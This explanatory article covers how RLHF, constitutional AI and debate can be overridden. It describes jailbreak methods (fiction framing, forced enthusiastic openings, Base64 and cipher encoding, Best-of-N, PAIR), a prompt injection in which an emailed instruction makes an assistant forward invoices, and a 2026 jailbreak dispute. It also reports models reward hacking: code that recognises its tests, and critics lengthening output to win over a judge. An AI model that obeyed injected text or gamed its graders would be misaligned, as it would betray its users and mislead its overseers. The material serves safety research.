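# How RLHF, constitutional AI and debate can be overridden: jailbreaks, prompt injection and manipulated judges

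## The three training methods and what each one relies on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), constitutional AI and debate are methods for training a language model to behave as its developers intend. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With only this training, it may follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on web pages, and it will continue an abusive passage as fluently as a polite one. Developers therefore train it further, with a signal that favours the answers they want.

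The methods differ in where that signal comes from. In RLHF, it comes from people who compare answers. In constitutional AI, much of it comes from a model that compares answers using written principles, and in debate it comes from a judge who has followed an argument between two models. Companies use RLHF and constitutional AI to build products, while debate is still a research proposal. Any of these methods can fail by accident, through poor data or a badly worded principle. They can also fail because someone, or the model in training, produces text that exploits what they rely on.

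### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. This produced a reasonable starting model, and the contractors then ranked between four and nine of its answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave up to 36 judgements that one answer was better than another, since nine answers form 36 pairs.

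From these comparisons OpenAI fitted a reward model: a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y), the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption behind this step, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Under it, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

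P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The formula gives a response a 50% chance of being chosen over another when their rewards are equal, about 73% when its reward is one point higher, and about 88% when it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability this formula gives to the contractors' actual choices.

What remains is to train the assistant itself, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers likelier. The goal is to

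maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, and E[…] is the average over many such pairs. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is computed by dividing the policy's probability for each answer it writes by the reference model's probability for the same answer, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the copy would seldom have written. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the copy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives the objective in this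 form.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, it keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into one high-scoring reply. Their formula for the best possible policy shows how much hangs on β:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by a single point. With β at 1, the mistake makes that answer about 2.7 times likelier, relative to the others, than correct rewards would have made it. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (The same formula let Rafailov and colleagues skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. Many developers now do this, and the outcome depends on the comparisons just as much.)

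The method worked well by the contractors' own standard, since they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

RLHF relies on a reward model that is right about inputs outside its training data. Ouyang and colleagues ran a mild test of this. They trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors whose choices were used in training. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement. But the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, mostly OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the data was in English. Someone who wants to get around the training will look for prompts unlike those. The KL penalty doesn't help against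 such prompts, because it is averaged over the training prompts and, like the reward model, is no longer used after release.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also trained assistants by RLHF and had run into two problems. The method used tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody could tell from reading them what the training was for. The labellers had also rewarded evasive answers, so the assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with a short written list of principles, the constitution, and a model that applies it.

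Training begins with critique and revision. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt written to elicit a harmful response, and it usually gives one. The researchers then have the model criticise its answer by one of the principles and rewrite it. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the model rewrites its answer to advise strongly against it. Bai and colleagues generated four such rounds for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh language model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

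The second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is RLHF with a model's comparisons replacing human ones for harmlessness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and chooses between them. Under one of the principles, the better answer is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each letter, fitted a reward model to those probabilities, and trained the policy against it as in RLHF. All 135,296 helpfulness comparisons still came from humans. Crowd workers found the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm.

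Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It replaces a list of standalone principles and mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with a few absolute prohibitions. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company now uses the text at several stages of training, not only to supply a judge with principles. Claude models use it to produce practice conversations and to rank possible answers, and both can go into the training of later models. Any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with the constitution. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of it.

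Human preferences are also still part of the process. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the later training aimed at the constitution's values, and listed "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. RLHF relies on people's choices between answers, so these models combine the two methods.

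Constitutional AI relies on a model that can tell whose instructions count. Principles reach the model as text, like everything else it reads. The 2022 feedback model received the principle and the two answers in a single passage, and had to rely on its own reading to separate the rule from the material it was judging. An assistant at work has a harder version of this task, with requests, documents and search results all arriving in one stream. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three parties whose instructions carry weight, called principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. Instructions inside a web page or a shared file are information for Claude to consider, and it has no duty to obey them. But the model must still apply this written rule correctly to every new page it reads.

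### Debate

Both methods so far assume that someone, or some model, can look at an answer and see whether it is good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a training game for questions where that fails because the answer is too complicated to check directly. It has five rules:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
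3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, who has seen the question, the answers and the statements, decides who wins.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and each model learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to know about passport services beforehand or weigh every argument about every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other's case. After training,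 a user can take a model's answer without running the debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. The paper presents this as something to test in each setting. Its only experiment with machines was a simple one in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, by revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. With six pixels revealed, the judge was right 88.9% of the time after a debate and 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random.

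Debate research has since moved to language models but is still experimental. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by having it play both solver and critic, with a weaker model as judge. They chose mathematics because they could check the final answers. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic received the remainder, so if the solver won six of eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The paper presents its results as evidence that debate training is feasible.

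Debate relies on a judge who is not fooled. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), conceded that people might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed point is too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe. It also noted that debate supplies a training signal for complicated goals but does not try to protect the trained model against adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network go wrong. A model trained on honest debates before an excellent judge could still be manipulated by a cleverly written prompt after release.

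### Override, and the forms it takes

An override uses text alone to get a trained system to do what its developers trained it not to do. It doesn't change the system's weights, the numbers that training sets. Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing does change them, so that is a different kind of attack. Overriding a judge means using text alone to get a wrong verdict from it.

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation, written by the user, that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In the example of the neighbour's wifi, the user asks for a way in and is refused, then deliberately gets a working method from the model by presenting the same request as a scene for a novel. People disagree about exactly what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic, for instance, distinguishes jailbreaks from a user's unverifiable claim to be a nurse, which takes less effort.

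In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The model reads material on the user's behalf and follows instructions in it that go against the user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. In one message, a stranger tells the assistant to forward the user's invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. Forwarding invoices isn't harmful in itself, and the user might ask for it on another day. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can therefore still fail here, because it mistakes the stranger's instruction for the user's.

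Reward hacking requires no attacker; it happens when the policy learns during training to raise its score without doing the intended task better. A coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests may learn to write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected results but doesn't otherwise work. Bai and colleagues saw a milder case when they trained their constitutional model for too long. It began adding stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for", even in answer to a question about racial superiority.

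Judge hacking is the same failure when the score comes from a judge with systematic errors. The term also covers arguments in a debate that exploit those errors. Kenton and colleagues saw this in preliminary runs where the critic's output had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The critiques overrode the judge even though its weights were frozen throughout. Training changed only the weights of the policy, which was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

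The same text can be prompt injection or judge hacking, depending on where it came from. Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications, and one application contains a hidden line telling the model to give full marks. The line is prompt injection if the applicant put it there, and judge hacking if a model in training wrote it because such lines had raised its score.

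## What counts as a jailbreak and how success is measured

Tricking a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent is clearly a jailbreak, but jailbreaks are harder to recognise when a model refuses a request in one form and grants nearly the same request in another. In June 2026 the US government treated such a case as a national security matter, and Anthropic took its two most capable models offline.

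### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find software flaws and write code to exploit them better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers, to keep those abilities from the public. Anthropic had concluded from its own and outside tests that these safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

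Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way past them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace what followed to a phone call on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while discussing something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that evening.

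Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the most detailed public account of the technique in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had privately shown her the research paper and asked for her opinion, though she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers asked several Claude models to review code for security issues, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers then asked the models to fix the code. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test the fixes.

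Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. People who defend software need a model to repair a bug, explain why the repair matters and write a test that confirms it. She argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing code.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, did describe it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", one that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify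 the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

The government's reasons are harder to establish. Just Security noted soon after the order that officials had published neither the order nor the grounds for it. The reasons they gave reporters go well beyond the jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports the most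 serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem or was never told what it was.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, set out its case in a post that the newsletter thezvi reprinted. He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's abilities will get them. He concluded that Anthropic must patch any vulnerability, "big or small".

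Moussouris judges a request by its purpose, but an attacker can also ask a model to fix code, and Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch. On her definition, someone who used a patch from Fable 5 this way wouldn't have jailbroken it. She accepts some risk of this kind. Kahn (2026) reports that she thinks the technique is easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighs any use attackers make of it.

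Anthropic judges a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools an attacker already has, so its seriousness depends partly on other companies' models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes harmless by this measure.

No current model could meet Sacks's standard. Herrera and Nolan report that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, while many security experts say every AI model can be jailbroken in some way. thezvi distinguishes two demands that the administration's account treats as one. Anthropic could block one reported technique within days, but it couldn't promise that nobody would find another.

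Anthropic's description fits the public evidence best. Sacks is right that a flaw in Fable 5's guardrails could matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, but only if it lets users get something the weaker model couldn't have supplied. The claim reported by Fox Business would meet that condition, but nobody has published evidence for it. However, Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models, and in late June the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity of the flaw as contested.

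### Refusing a topic and preventing a harm

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same flaws. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the classifier detects the request but doesn't remove Fable 5's ability to find the flaws.

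So the fix restored a refusal but took little away from an attacker, because of how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by risk, in a list it published after the dispute. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Finding flaws is high-risk if other widely available models can't find them, and the classifiers should block that too. It is low-risk if other models can find them, and fixing simple or already known flaws is benign. But classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic has them block many low-risk requests as well, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

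Someone who gets a request through the safety margin has made the model do something it normally refuses, but may not have obtained anything harmful. The number of refusals broken therefore depends partly on how cautious the developer was. A wider margin creates more refusals to break, even if protection against dangerous requests is unchanged. It also hinders legitimate users. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain.

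Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, explains that the new model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the request that Fable 5 refused in June now counts as ordinary use.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in an area of misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The difference matters because a serious attack usually takes many steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step but meet a refusal at the next, and must find another jailbreak or do the work unaided. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can use the same method throughout.

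Anthropic expects that people will find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported progress towards one. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the rest by monitoring.

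Anthropic is developing a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores four things: how broad the jailbreak is, how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, however broad or easy it is.

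Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Narrow jailbreaks can still rate highly, because the draft lets assessors raise a level, though never lower it, when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in software that many people use.

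The scale is for judging one jailbreak at a time, and each judgement needs an expert. This is impractical for researchers who run thousands of attempts against several models, so they usually report a cruder measure.

### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a grader marks as successful. Two researchers testing the same attack on the same model can get very different rates, because the rate depends on what the grader counts as a success and how many tries the attacker gets.

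In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance. Answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, and level 3 included answers with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. Counting only level 5 would give a lower success rate for the same answers. The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its information was right, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as a success.

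Most researchers now use language models to grade responses, since people are slow and expensive. Some use a panel of models to reduce errors, as the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did when it tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. In the June version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), at least two of three judge models had to confirm each apparent success. The revised version, which adds Fable 5.1, requires at least four of five judges to do so.

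A simple calculation shows what such a change can do. Suppose that each judge wrongly flags 20% of harmless answers and correctly flags 80% of harmful ones, and that the judges make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Harmless answers counted as successes | Harmful answers counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 80% |
| Two of three | 10% | 90% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 74% |

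The stricter rule nearly eliminates false alarms but misses about a quarter of real successes. The Italian panels re-graded only apparent successes, so neither rule could catch harmful answers that the first check had missed.

#### How many attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

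1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. That chance rises to about 63% with a hundred attempts and over 99% with five hundred. A model that resists 99% of single attempts may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can automatically send many prompts.

The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. Suppose that a model always complies with one harmful request in a hundred and always refuses the others. The average success rate is also 1%, but trying every request a hundred times will still succeed only on that one. The formula overestimates the attacker's success in this case, but it can underestimate it when the attacker learns from each refusal. PAIR, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, does this by using a second model to rewrite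 the prompt after reading the target's reply. The developer may also intervene before the attacker has finished. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its tests partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its answers, so repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false success. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a thousand harmless answers will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time. An attack called Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions of it, so it can score well without ever getting a harmful answer.

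#### How often graders are wrong

Two figures describe a grader's errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of really harmful answers that the grader flags. For single attempts, they link the reported rate to the true one:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time against each of two models. A grader with 50% precision and 90% recall will report an 18% success rate for the first model, while a grader with 90% precision and 30% recall will report about 3% for the second. A reader who sees only these rates might conclude that the first model is six times as easy to jailbreak.

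*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated judges with human labellers on answers produced by attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An automated judge called StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers. They found 1,437 harmful, so the judge's precision was about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its remark that answers grow rarer towards the harmful end of the scale support the lower figure.) The study can't measure the judge's recall because nobody labelled the answers the judge had passed as safe.

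The researchers also tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The graders did little better. One widely used grader, trained for HarmBench, was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the time on another's. Moving the threshold didn't help much. Combining graders into a panel didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. One grader was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on answers that all the others misjudged. The assumption of independent errors in the table above is therefore too generous.

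Every answer in the sample had already fooled or convinced one judge. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade and make up most of the output in a typical test, so these figures don't mean that half of all published verdicts are wrong. The target models were also small by current standards. But the answers in the sample are the kind that determine an attack's success rate, which counts the answers a grader has flagged.

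The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each success rate by the grader's precision. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of any attack to the lowest. The correction is rough because it doesn't restore successes that the grader missed. It also doesn't account for Best-of-N producing several flagged answers to one request, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success. At 22% precision, ten flagged answers would include a real success about 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

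A later section covers how often each kind of attack succeeds against current models. Any such rate depends on the grader and the rules of the test as well as the model.

### Whether a jailbroken model still gives good answers

Even a correctly graded success may be of little use to an attacker. Many jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher or elaborate role-play, which may make the model answer badly. Researchers call this loss of quality a jailbreak tax. If it were large and reliable, developers could count it as protection.

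In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested in May 2026 how much scientific ability five Claude models kept when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers applied each jailbreak to questions from five multiple-choice tests, mainly in biology, which stood in for harmful questions. For every combination of jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of prompting the model to reason and answer, and kept the best score.

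The loss is relative to the model's normal score, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as a 10% loss. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Much of the difference came from how well the models could read the ciphers, since a model can't reason about a question it can't read. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

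The loss also depended on the task. It averaged 12.0% across models on a biology test that mostly requires recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require much more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak and the problem compete for the same capacity, but they didn't test this. They treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

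A jailbreak can get past the classifiers without making the model much less capable. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text to put in front of a request, evaded Anthropic's biology classifier in 92% to 100% of cases on the three protected models and reduced their ability by less than 5%. The added text misleads the classifier without disguising the question, so the model can probably ignore it and answer normally. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced the model's ability by about a third.

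Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Their evidence supports this for questions with short answers, but parts of the design may understate how much capability an attacker would lose. A model that understands nothing still scores about 25% on a four-option test by guessing. Picking the best of ten prompting methods, as the study did, requires knowing the right answers, and an attacker usually doesn't know them. The evasion rates come from a separate set of 25 harmful prompts, for which the researchers checked whether the classifier blocked the exchange, not the quality of the answers.

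Results may differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards had to carry out a task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Much of the misuse that developers worry about, such as cyberattacks, is more like this kind of work than a multiple-choice test.

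## Why training on human feedback leaves jailbreaks possible

The jailbreaks described so far worked on models that developers had trained at length to refuse harmful requests. Some researchers explain how particular models failed, while others claim to prove that any useful model trained this way can be made to fail. Developers can repair a flaw in one model's training, but if the method has a limit, more of the same training won't be enough.

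### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), is that safety training fails in two ways: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because a model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. These objectives usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict. For example, a user asks for something harmful and tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Developers train models to follow harmless instructions, such as the one about the phrase. Once the model has written the phrase, it is unlikely to refuse, because text that starts enthusiastically seldom turns into a refusal.

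Mismatched generalization happens because a model's pretraining covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters. Its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in Base64, so it could understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, mostly built on these two ideas, against GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the unmodified requests and Claude with none. One combination of techniques raised compliance to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude, and for every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing them.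 At least one worked on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

These models are more than three years old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Comparisons between versions of an attack are more useful because they test the explanation. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic phrase worked on 22% of requests, but asking it to begin with a plain greeting worked on only 6%. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. Encoding requests in Base64 worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't interpret the text.

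Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve either problem. The conflict in the training objective would remain, and larger models would gain abilities that safety training might not cover. For example, Wei and colleagues expected future models to follow instructions in ciphers that GPT-4 couldn't read reliably.

As expected, stronger Claude models read ciphers that weaker ones couldn't in tests by Zhu and colleagues. But the tests used harmless questions, so they don't show that safety training falls behind these growing abilities. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) later gave some support to the idea of competing objectives, through experiments on attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Some heads promote continuing the text and others promote safety, and changing their strength can switch a model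 from refusing to complying.

Even so, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they attacked, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Their experiments show that jailbreaks existed in 2023, but their claim that jailbreaks are inherent to the method depends on what the training objective does.

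### What the RLHF objective leaves behind

The RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution for each prompt. For a prompt x, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y) / ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The reward r equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

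−β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / [ref(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π\*, the objective becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. This is Rafailov and colleagues' formula with the constant Z(x) written out.

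An exponential is never zero. If the reference model could give an answer, then no finite reward, however low, makes that answer impossible. Suppose that every answer to a prompt is either harmful or safe, and that safe answers score higher by some gap. Then

odds of a harmful answer after training = odds before training · exp(−gap/β)

If the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2, the odds before training are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The table shows the probability after ideal training:

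| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00008 | about 5 in 10³⁶ |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With β at 1 and a gap of 8, an attacker would need about 12,000 tries on average to get one harmful answer. If an unfamiliar prompt shrinks the gap to 1, ten independent tries will produce at least one harmful answer almost 60% of the time.

The second column shows why a probability above zero isn't dangerous in itself. An event with a chance of 5 in 10³⁶ will never happen in practice. An attacker needs a prompt on which the gap nearly disappears, and the derivation doesn't prove that such a prompt exists.

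It also doesn't describe what happens on prompts outside the training set. The reward model isn't used after release, so the only gap on a new prompt is the one implied by the policy's behaviour. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives the rearranged formula, which calculates the reward from the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the implied gap is small, the policy responds to the prompt much as it would have before training. How often this happens depends on how well the network generalises, which is the question Wei and colleagues raised.

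In practice, training also falls short of the theoretical optimum on familiar prompts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared common methods with that optimum on safety and text summarisation. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell short, as did the direct method of Rafailov and colleagues. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close.

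*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason jailbreaks remain possible. Many methods train a model only to widen the margin in likelihood between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so both can become more likely. If the preferred answer rises from 10% to 30% and the rejected one from 2% to 3%, the margin has widened, but the model gives the bad answer more often.

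### Arguments that jailbreaks are unavoidable

A proof that jailbreaks must exist has to assume that the model stays useful, because a model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken. The published proofs also assume much more than this.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad writer has a small weight, α, which safety training makes smaller. A prompt acts as evidence about which writer is at work. Each sentence that the bad writer would be likelier to produce shifts the odds towards it, as in Bayes' rule. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by eᵈ on average, the number of sentences needed to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad writer's is at most

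[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d

This number is small because it depends on the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20 from experiments on Llama models. With d at 5 and ε at 0.1, about seven sentences are enough even if the bad writer's weight is one in ten trillion.

They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad writer. Text from the copy made the original model disagreeable after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted. They also found that d was about five times larger in the RLHF model than in the model before RLHF, and conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from stand-ins and from two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, that are much milder than helping with a weapon.

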